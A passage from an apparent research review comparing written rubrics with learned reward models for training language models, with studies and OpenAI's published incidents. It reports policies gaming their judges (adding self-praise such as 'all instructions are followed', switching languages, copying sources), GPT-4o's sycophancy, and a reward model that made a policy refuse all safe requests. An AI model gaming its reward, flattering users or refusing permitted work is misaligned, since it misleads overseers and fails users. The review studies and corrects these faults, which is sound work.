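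In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The best rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. These runs show that better rubrics delay over-optimization, but they compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so they don't show whether rubrics resist it better than learned scores.

### When each reward wins

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used much stronger learned scores. The policy being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each of a large set of real user requests. The researchers used a reward to pick the better response, then trained the policy with DPO on the 40% of pairs that differed most. They compared three rewards, which were a checklist specific to each request, the 27-billion-parameter reward model Skywork, and a smaller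 reward model, ArmoRM. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the checklists and scored responses on each item from 0 to 100, with help from short programs where code could check an item.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (average of four scores) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
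| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The paper prints 76.0 as Skywork's IFEval average, but its four scores average 76.4.

The checklist won the first three benchmarks, which test whether a response follows specific instructions. Skywork won Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a language model compares whole responses to ordinary requests. Each reward did best on tests that resemble it, a more modest result than the paper's title suggests. Adjusting for length cut Skywork's lead on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 4.4, so part of that lead came from length. Adjusting for style slightly increased its lead on Arena-Hard.

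Skywork's wins are the clearest sign in these experiments that a learned score can improve qualities a checklist neglects. But training with Skywork also made the policy worse at answering the question asked, which people clearly value. On FollowBench requests that limit what an answer should cover, such as one to consider inflation when discussing interest rates, the policy's success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.8% after training with Skywork and rose to 66.4% after training with the checklist.

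Safety is the best example in favor of learned scores. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote their checklists to capture what each user asked for, which usually doesn't include refusing a harmful request. On the safety portion of RewardBench, which tests whether a score ranks the better of two fixed responses higher, the checklists were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. The researchers say their method is no substitute for safety training. RewardBench involves no optimization, though, so the result doesn't show that a policy trained with Skywork would stay safe.

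It can also be hard to tell whether a learned score reflects an unlisted quality or noise. When asked for a sentence with the word "dense", the policy wrote one about a dense forest that let in little sunlight and another about dense vegetation on a forest floor. The checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0. Viswanathan and colleagues regard Skywork's larger gap as oversensitivity. A writing teacher might prefer the first sentence because it shows what "dense" means, but we can't tell from the two scores whether Skywork rated it higher for that reason.

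Every checklist also included a broad requirement that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone. The researchers added it because, in early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The requirement resembles the fixed criterion that recovered part of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Because this requirement puts several qualities on the list, the comparison is a weak test of what happens to qualities left off it.

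Researchers sometimes cite Gunjal and colleagues as evidence that rubrics beat preference-based rewards, but none of their baselines was a reward model fitted to comparisons. They compared rubrics with a language model that rated whole responses from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

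| Reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Rating of the whole response | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A judge that rates the whole response can reward any quality, as a learned score can, but it did worst in this comparison. However, HealthBench also scores answers with written criteria, which favors policies trained on such criteria. The researchers' other main test, GPQA-Diamond, is multiple choice, so it can't measure most losses in unlisted qualities. They found that removing all the pitfall criteria left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. They suggest that language models are bad at predicting the faults a policy will commit, which would help explain why machine-written rubrics do so little to discourage bad content.

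### Better results or smaller losses

A reward can produce better benchmark results while protecting less of what developers left unspecified. A policy that gains ten points on listed qualities and loses five on unlisted ones might still look better overall than one that gains two and loses nothing. Researchers often treat the reward with better benchmark results as the one that protects more, however.

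Very little evidence directly tests whether a learned score prevents these losses. Zhang and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues each included both kinds of reward and had a judge compare whole responses without seeing the training criteria. But the judges gave only an overall verdict, in which a gain in one quality can hide a loss in another. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured specific qualities outside the rubric before and after training, but neither trained a policy on a learned preference score for comparison. In the medical experiments, scoring a response against the whole list at once preserved more than summing scores for each item, but the judge that did so had not been trained on comparisons collected for the purpose.

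Other training results are even less help in choosing between written criteria and learned scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) found that rubric rewards improved three policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, so training on rubrics doesn't always make whole responses look worse. But it compared those rewards only with other rubrics.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose several qualities the rubric leaves out, such as conciseness, warmth and candor about uncertainty, before training one copy of a policy on the rubric and another on a learned score. People would then rate those qualities at points where both copies had improved equally on the qualities the rubric lists. Without that matching, the reward that produced less improvement would usually appear safer. Some raters should have had no part in labeling the comparisons used to train the learned score, because that score has an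 advantage with the people whose judgments it imitates.

### What comparisons can carry

The rule for fitting a learned score shows why comparisons can't teach it the value of a quality that never differs within a pair. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of qualities, with weight v_j on quality j. After each pair, fitting changes v_j in proportion to

(1 − P) · (amount of quality j in the chosen response − amount in the rejected one)

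where P is the probability that the model had assigned to the annotator's choice. If both responses are equally relevant in every pair, the second factor is always zero and the weight on relevance never changes, although a real reward model might still react to relevance because of what it learned in pretraining.

Annotators also have to notice the difference. Suppose they choose an honest response over a misleading one 90% of the time when they notice the misleading one, and otherwise choose at random. If they always notice, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the two scores ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 apart. If they notice in one pair out of five, they choose the honest response 58% of the time and the gap shrinks to ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32, about one seventh as large. In the earlier four-attribute example, one seventh of the proper weight was just enough to keep utility from falling below its starting level.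 Real trade-offs may require more weight than that, and if misleading answers also sound more confident, annotators may prefer them.

It seems to matter which responses annotators compare. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a reward model fitted only to the Gemini pairs produced the worst HealthBench score in the comparison. The responses in each pair presumably differed in ways that mattered little for the weaker policy's own answers, and they may rarely have contained its mistakes.

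### Combining the two

Some developers use comparisons to build or weight the criteria. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, rewarding both when the scores matched people's choices. Without such training, rubrics can miss many differences that people care about. When ready-made models wrote a rubric and scored each response separately, they gave the better response the higher score in only 42.1% of cases on average. Using rubrics to compare the two responses side by side raised this to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ties, which yes-or-no verdicts often produce. They replace each verdict with the scoring model's probability of yes minus its probability of no. This produces fewer ties but makes a score harder to check by hand.

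*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) fits the weights of written criteria to preference pairs and shows how much each criterion contributed to a choice, so an overseer can read the criteria and trace the result. But a quality that matches none of the criteria gets no weight, however strongly annotators reacted to it.

Adding a separate score for the whole response avoids that limit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric, an overall rating and code that checks exact requirements such as length. It includes the overall rating because criteria scored one at a time can miss how the parts of a response work together. Mu and colleagues used the same structure earlier, adding a rule-based score to a learned preference score.

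Including the learned score as only part of the reward could still help. Suppose the rubric weights its listed qualities correctly and the learned score weights every quality correctly. If the learned score makes up a share m of the reward, the omitted qualities get m times their proper weight instead of none. In the four-attribute example, half the proper weight prevented most of the loss. But the learned score also brings biases toward features such as flattery, and nobody has a reliable way to remove those biases while keeping the useful part of the score.

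The stated weights can also misrepresent how much each score influences training. GRPO responds to differences within a group of responses, so if rubric scores typically differ by 0.05 and learned scores by 1, the learned score almost entirely determines the result of an equal mix. Developers have to put the two scores on a common scale for the weights to reflect their influence. If they also log the scores separately, reviewers can look for responses with high learned scores but low rubric scores. Each such response may reveal a missing criterion or a bias in the learned score, and a person has to read it to decide which.

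## Experiments in correcting a reward

A readable reward makes training safer only if someone acts on what they read. When someone notices a fault in the policy's responses, they can add or change a criterion in the rubric, have the judge apply it to stored responses, resume training and look for new faults.

*AdvancedIF* (2025), on training models to follow instructions, describes a simple correction to the reward. Early in training, the policy added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge scored those responses too highly as a result. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, telling the judge to check for such attempts to inflate the score. They report that these criteria "fully address this issue" in their experiments.

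The scoring rule probably helped. The reward was 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a response that failed either new criterion earned nothing. If the criterion scores had been summed instead, self-praise could still have raised the reward. Suppose a rubric has eleven criteria of equal weight, one of which prohibits self-praise. An honest response that meets that criterion and seven of the others earns 8/11. If the response adds self-praise and is wrongly credited with two more criteria as a result, it fails the self-praise criterion but still earns 9/11.

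A developer can do this arithmetic on stored responses before resuming training. The earlier formula for changing a weight also works for adding a criterion, but the judge first has to score the old responses on it. The check can't show what the policy will write once self-praise no longer raises the reward. In *AdvancedIF*, the judge's agreement with human verdicts was only 0.728, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after the researchers trained it for the task. There could well be a subtler way to mislead the judge.

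### Criteria from comparisons during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used a language model at every training step to look for faults less obvious than self-praise. For each prompt, the current policy wrote eight responses, and either the starting model or the policy from the previous step wrote eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compared them in pairs and wrote weighted criteria for important differences that the rubric didn't cover. The researchers told it to use only qualities found in one of the responses and to watch for reward hacking. After a second pass merged duplicates, about eight new criteria remained, and the judge applied them alongside the human-written ones.

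The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 scientific ones. The table's last column gives results for the policies trained on scientific prompts, and the other columns give results for those trained on general prompts.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
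| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The headline gain of "up to 8%" over fixed rubrics is the 8.6-point difference on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for length cuts it to 2.4 points, or 3.5 for the version that used the starting model. After that adjustment, the general requirements, which came from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, did about as well as comparisons with the previous step. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions out of 198. The gain of about four points on Arena-Hard is better evidence for the method.

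Many of the new criteria concerned reproducible reasoning, practicality and resistance to gaming. One required a response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", the kind of fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found rubrics rarely penalize.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them. The distance between the training update under the rubric and the update under the true reward is then at most

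S · Σ |weight of each missing criterion|

where S measures how strongly the policy's parameters affect the probabilities of its responses. Adding a missing criterion with its correct weight lowers this limit. Adding one that people don't value raises it by the weight of that criterion, so the result depends on whether the language model proposes the right criteria.

One of the paper's own examples shows how its method could propose a wrong criterion. The prompt is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for saying that limewater turns milky. One response adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues suggest is a desirable addition that the rubric doesn't cover. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that addition would reward a false statement.

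The study didn't separately test for new kinds of hacking after the criteria changed, but the policy seems to have found at least one, which was switching languages to confuse the judge. The instructions to o3-mini warn about this, and a published sample of new criteria includes a rule against it. Comparing two sets of responses also can't reveal a bad habit that appears equally in both. Comparing with the starting model should reveal habits acquired slowly over training, which a comparison with the previous step could miss.

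### Criteria that change with the policy

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. Before training, a language model used web search results to write criteria for most prompts, and these applied throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 read the policy's answers to a prompt and its search results, and wrote further criteria for strengths and faults that the existing ones missed.

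One fault, copying passages word for word, came from another part of the reward, which scored citations on whether they supported the claims attached to them. A policy can score well on that part by copying, and a negative criterion can penalize copying enough to cancel the gain.

To limit costs, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the responses to a prompt score the same, then keeps the remaining criteria whose scores vary most. This could undo a successful repair. Once no response copies its sources, all responses score the same on the criterion against copying, so the system deletes it. If copying returned, GPT-4.1 would have to detect it again.

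Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the criteria.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly and gave the system a memory. One language model examines each response for signs of reward hacking and for flaws in the criteria that may have encouraged it. Another summarizes its findings at each step. Before editing the criteria, the system retrieves the last four summaries and searches the whole history for similar problems and earlier repairs. It can then add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria, and it records each change.

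The researchers trained the same model under four arrangements, using one set of criteria for all the prompts in a subject:

| Criteria used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial set, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Changed during training, without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final set from an earlier run, never changed | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
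| Changed during training, with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Revising the criteria using evidence from only one step brought almost no improvement. When the system had memory, it improved the criteria, and most of the benefit remained when another policy trained on the final set from the start. The differences between the last two rows are small compared with the roughly one-point variation Wu and colleagues found when they repeatedly tested a single trained policy on the same benchmarks.

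AMARIS checks for hacking continually, but it uses the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score the responses and to check them. If the model wrongly scores a response as meeting a criterion, it may also fail to flag that response as suspicious. The benchmark results don't show whether hacking became rarer.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also search for exploits before the policy can learn them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a response that would satisfy every criterion in a rubric but contain a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, one such response named Paris but placed France in Asia. It satisfied the rubric because the rubric checked only the name of the city.

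An attack counts only if the judge gives the response full marks and another model finds that the defect seriously lowers its quality. A repair model then rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version if the bad response fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds, and the system keeps a record of past attacks to help prevent later edits from reopening old gaps.

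The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of paired responses, where a good rubric should score the better response higher. Accuracy averaged 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompts and 74.0% for the best alternative method. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a bad response, accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one set, repairs based on these descriptions reduced accuracy to 69.1%, from 74.7% without repair. An actual bad response evidently helps ensure that the repair addresses a real defect.

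The repairs mostly changed the wording. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria. If the 2,000 training rubrics were about that long, a person spending thirty seconds on each criterion could read them all in about 78 hours. They could do this before training starts, because the repairs are finished by then.

Policies trained on these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other machine-written rubrics. They also led whenever the benchmarks adjusted for length or style, which Yang and colleagues call "indirect evidence" of less hacking. A direct test would be to count how many of the trained policy's perfect-scoring responses had serious defects. In the main experiments, one Gemini model wrote the attacks, confirmed the defects, made the repairs and reviewed them, so a defect it couldn't recognize would pass through every stage.

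### Changing how the criteria count

Some repairs keep the criteria but change how they affect the reward. The simplest, *Rubric Dropout*, ignored a different random part of each rubric at every step. It scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remained comparable.

Suppose two responses each lead a third by four points on the full rubric. One leads on a single criterion worth four points, and the other on four criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by two points on average. But the first response leads by either four points or zero, while the second leads by one to three points seven times out of eight. Training therefore gets a noisier signal about a trick that satisfies one criterion than about a response that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method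 works and don't claim to have established it.

Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria cover the same thing, the chance that all three are dropped together is only 12.5%. Grouping similar criteria and dropping whole groups gave better results.

They also checked for hacking more closely than most of the other studies did, by having a stronger judge grade the policy every 20 steps. In ordinary medical training, the gap between the training judge's score and the stronger judge's widened from 29 to 44 points. Dropping about half the criteria reduced the average gap late in training from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were kept. For the smallest policy, dropping criteria made no difference to the medical score late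 in training. The method slows exploitation of a rubric but doesn't correct bad criteria.

One of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues had counted was giving credit for content that isn't in the response. Fan and Yoon (2026) targeted this error in *MetaRubric*. In one case, a judge credited a response with asking where the patient lives, although the response said only that guidelines differ by region.

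To measure this error, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 write two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had received credit. One version deleted everything the criterion required but kept the general statements, and the other did the reverse. The training judges then graded the edited versions.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting the required content | Credit kept after deleting general statements |
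| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Credit in the middle column should have fallen almost to zero. Some of it may have been deserved if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content, but that would have to happen very often to explain these figures. Developers can run the same test on any judge before training.

MetaRubric mainly repairs the reward by having the judge give three scores on each criterion, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. On most tasks, a small model also takes a multiple-choice quiz using only the response, and the policy gets a higher reward when the response contains the answers, which reassuring phrases don't provide. Between training stages, the system rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to kinds of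 criteria that the policy often fails.

For a 4-billion-parameter policy, ordinary rubric training raised the accuracy score on HealthBench's harder prompts from 8.8 to 10.6, and MetaRubric raised it to 13.0. Removing the checks for content and evidence lowered MetaRubric's score by 1.2 points. But a variant of the training algorithm reached 13.3 without any repair to the rubric. Each figure comes from one training run. The policy's answers also did better on the quiz, but that isn't independent evidence, because the policy had trained on quizzes of the same kind. Fan and Yoon's main comparisons don't measure how much empty credit remained after the repair or whether the policy had found another way to earn it.

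### Repairing a learned score

Developers can correct a learned preference score by relabeling comparisons, as Movva and colleagues did, or adding new ones, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and then refitting the reward model. Such a repair can have as specific an aim as a new criterion, but its effects are harder to confine. Refitting can change any score on any prompt, so the developer has to repeat all the earlier tests, whereas editing one prompt's rubric leaves the rewards on every other prompt unchanged.

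That spread can also be useful. If new comparisons train a reward model to stop favoring flattery, it may also stop doing so on prompts that weren't in the comparisons. A developer with prompt-specific rubrics has to add a criterion to each rubric, as *AdvancedIF* did.

Other repairs don't target a particular fault. Developers can fit several reward models and use their average score or the lowest one. If three models give a response 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, taking the lowest removes most of the reward for whatever the first two overrated. If all three learned from the same data to reward flattery, a flattering response's lowest score will still be high. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, according to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. Developers can also average the models' parameters to get a single model. With either method, nobody can predict which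 faults will shrink.

A length correction is much more predictable. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word response 2.1 and a 200-word response 1.8. Subtracting 0.4 for every 100 words changes the scores to 0.9 and 1.0, which reverses the order. Anyone can calculate the effect on every stored response, just as they can with a rubric weight. More elaborate versions train the model to separate the part of its score that reflects length. Length can be corrected this precisely because a program can count words, but flattery and false confidence have no similar count. A length penalty also lowers the scores of responses that need to be long.

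None of these studies repaired the same fault in both kinds of reward, so they did not measure a difference in time, cost or side effects. The argument that rubrics are easier to correct is therefore based on how the two kinds of reward work.

### Readable criteria that nobody approved

The automatic repairs weaken one of the main arguments for rubrics because, as in Jia and colleagues' system, models write criteria during training that nobody approves before they are used. OnlineRubrics would write about 36,000 criteria for its 1,500 general prompts (about eight per prompt on each of three passes through the data), more than twice the 15,528 that people had written. Each criterion takes effect in the training step in which it is written. In MetaRubric's HealthBench training, models changed the wording or a label of 45% of the criteria in a set built from physicians' rubrics.

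An example from Rezaei and colleagues shows how much influence such additions can have. A chemist asks how to make a compound from glyoxal. The human-written rubric offers 51 points, with separate penalties for errors. Comparisons with the starting model added 13 criteria worth 43 points, nearly half of the new total. The reward is the score divided by the total points available, so a 10-point penalty for describing an impossible molecule fell from 20% of the maximum score to 11%, even though nobody had edited it.

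The same example lists criteria from the other version of the method. Several of them concern how a protein called NRF1 protects neurons and have nothing to do with glyoxal. Either the figure shows the wrong text or the system attached the criteria to the wrong prompt. Anyone who reads the criteria can see the mismatch, which is an advantage over a learned score, but someone has to read them.

A reviewer would need a record of every version of the criteria, the training steps at which each was used, the responses that prompted each edit, and the judge's model and instructions. Anyone with this record could recompute an old reward. AMARIS already keeps much of this, but the model that makes each change also writes the explanation for it. For *Rubric Dropout*, the record could be very short, because the prompt's identifier and the training step determine which criteria count.

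Approval also takes time, but MetaRubric changes its criteria only between stages of training, which would give people a chance to review them. It already accepts a rewording only if the change brings the judge closer to a panel of reference judges on held-out responses and a separate review finds the original requirement intact. People could then check all or some of the proposals that pass. Wu and colleagues report that updating every two steps did slightly better on several benchmarks than updating every step, so less frequent changes may do little harm to performance, although human review would need much longer intervals.

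A core set of criteria that no model may edit would protect the requirements people care about most. DR Tulu's initial criteria work somewhat like this, except that a model wrote most of them. The core also needs a guaranteed share of the reward, or a veto like the one in *AdvancedIF*, because the shrinking chemistry penalty shows that protecting the text isn't enough. MetaRubric similarly limits reweighting so that an optional criterion can't outweigh a comparable essential one.

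People may not know what belongs in the core until they have read some responses. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes this among practitioners using a tool for building automatic evaluations. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changed their idea of what the criteria should be, which the researchers called criteria drift. Revising a rubric during training therefore isn't a fault in itself, since careful human authors would do the same. But a reviewer who sees only the text of a proposed criterion may approve something they would reject after seeing which responses it rewards. A useful review would show the criterion alongside the responses from the current policy that it rewards.

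Developers could avoid approving changes during training by letting models revise the criteria in a trial run, having people review the final set, and then training a new policy on what they approve. The AMARIS results suggest that this could keep most of the benefit, though it requires a second run. But in MetaRubric, a new policy trained on the final rubrics scored 9.0 on HealthBench's harder prompts, below the 10.6 from ordinary training on the original rubrics. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria suited to the mistakes a policy makes late in training may be poor guidance at the start. AMARIS used one general set of criteria for all prompts, which may have made its final set easier to reuse.

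## What deployed systems and published documents show

Most of these correction experiments used small models that few people rely on. Companies with widely used assistants have also found faults in their rewards and published accounts of a few. A company chooses which faults to describe and in how much detail, and it rarely has a copy of the model trained on a different reward to compare with the one it released. Its account can show that a fault occurred, how people noticed it and what they changed, but not how common such faults are or whether another kind of reward would have prevented this one.

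### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear to OpenAI's staff. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

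OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals and decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

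OpenAI doesn't say whether the primary signal came from a reward model, written rules or both, so the case can't show which kind of reward resists sycophancy better. Like a learned preference score, the added signal rewarded whatever people approved of in a whole response, although a thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Separate tests can miss a combined effect. Suppose, for example, that the old reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.2 toward flattery. The candid answer still scores 0.1 higher after either change alone, but 0.1 lower after both.

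OpenAI's evaluations of the combined update also looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it probably shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for it, none of the launch tests measured it, and nobody had made it a reason to stop a launch.

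OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It inferred the cause from what had changed and from the fact that user feedback tends to favor agreeable answers. It didn't report a training run without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. Outsiders can't be sure how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, while the second calls the reward based on them an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second post to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before, and he considered it risky to use the ratings at all.

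OpenAI ended the immediate problem by restoring the old model, so the case provides little evidence about how easily the reward could have been repaired. For later models, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it collects. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials go well.

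### What a written criterion could have done

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. A written rule like this affects the policy only if the developer turns it into a reward or training examples, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it had done so.

Even if the reward had included a criterion against sycophancy, the thumbs signal could have outweighed it in a weighted sum, as it apparently outweighed the primary signal. Letting the criterion veto a response would have been safer, but only if the judge recognized sycophancy. Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or the agreement does harm, so the judge has to know more than the wording of the response. The general-purpose language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually preferred flattery, so they might have made poor judges of this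 criterion.

A written criterion would probably have made the sycophancy easier to find. If OpenAI had stored a verdict on sycophancy for each response, it could have compared the old and new versions of the model before launch. A test outside the reward allows the same comparison and is more trustworthy, because the model hasn't been trained to pass it. OpenAI later added evaluations of this kind.

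### Goblins

OpenAI had better evidence for the cause of a stranger fault. Its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins suggested including the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of creatures rose again.

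Conversations in which users had selected the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as other conversations. OpenAI then had Codex, its coding agent, compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score responses containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

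The method resembles the paired audits of learned scores, except that nobody had edited the responses to differ in only one feature. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Replacing each goblin with a more ordinary noun and rescoring the response would show whether the reward favored the word itself. OpenAI reports neither such a test nor the size of the score difference.

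OpenAI also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was a rubric or a learned score. If it was a rubric, reading it in advance probably wouldn't have helped much, because a criterion that rewards playful language looks reasonable and wouldn't lead a reviewer to expect goblins. Having responses from training and being able to see how each reward signal scored them did help, and that is possible with either kind of reward.

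The habit was harder to remove than the reward. The Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of creatures in the example responses it used to train GPT-5.5. It suspects a loop in which a reward makes a word more common, the model's responses become training examples, and the next model learns the word from them.

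OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. A policy can keep behavior it learned from a reward after developers remove that reward, and so can later models trained on its responses.

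### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI has also published a controlled comparison of learned scores with written rules, by Mu and colleagues. The company had used such rules in safety training since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. But the experiments used a simplified example policy, so they show how the method works but not the rules that OpenAI applied to its products.

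The policy sorts requests into three types: those that call for a brief refusal, those that call for a sympathetic one (such as a request for methods of self-harm), and those the model should answer. For each type, rules rank the possible responses. If someone asks for help with a violent crime, a short apology with a statement of inability ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that helps ranks last. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights of the rule-based features to ranked, machine-written responses by minimizing the average over pairs of

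loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the total reward, meaning the learned helpfulness score plus the weighted features. The loss reaches zero when the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the learned score gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a proper refusal 1.5. The loss is then 1.5, and the rules have to add 1.5 points more to the refusal than to the harmful answer. The right weights therefore depend on the learned score, and someone who reads only the rules can't predict the total. Refitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

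For comparison, annotators who knew the policy well rated responses to the same safety prompts, and Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on these ratings and the usual helpfulness data. The first model trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The annotators' instructions asked for a diverse set of responses to each prompt but didn't specify how many safe requests should have a refusal among their responses. Only a third did, so the data contained three times as many highly ranked refusals as poorly ranked ones. Although safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, this imbalance made needless refusals score almost as high as helpful answers.

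Mu and colleagues fixed the data by replacing one response to every safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. This targeted fix worked, but they discovered the fault only after a full training run. Scoring some refusals of safe requests beforehand would have revealed it. The rules avoid this particular fault because they directly penalize any needless refusal the policy writes.

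Members of the research team then judged responses from three policies without knowing which policy had written them:

| Reward used in training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned score for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Learned score with human safety ratings, after the repair | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Learned score for helpfulness, plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

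The rules struck a better balance between avoiding harmful responses and avoiding needless refusals, but the human ratings produced the fewest harmful responses. The choice therefore depends on how much worse a harmful response is than a needless refusal. The rules also required far less human labeling, only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. In another experiment with a smaller policy, adding the rules to the overcautious learned score reduced needless refusals by 16%. Written rules can correct a known bias in a learned score without replacing it.

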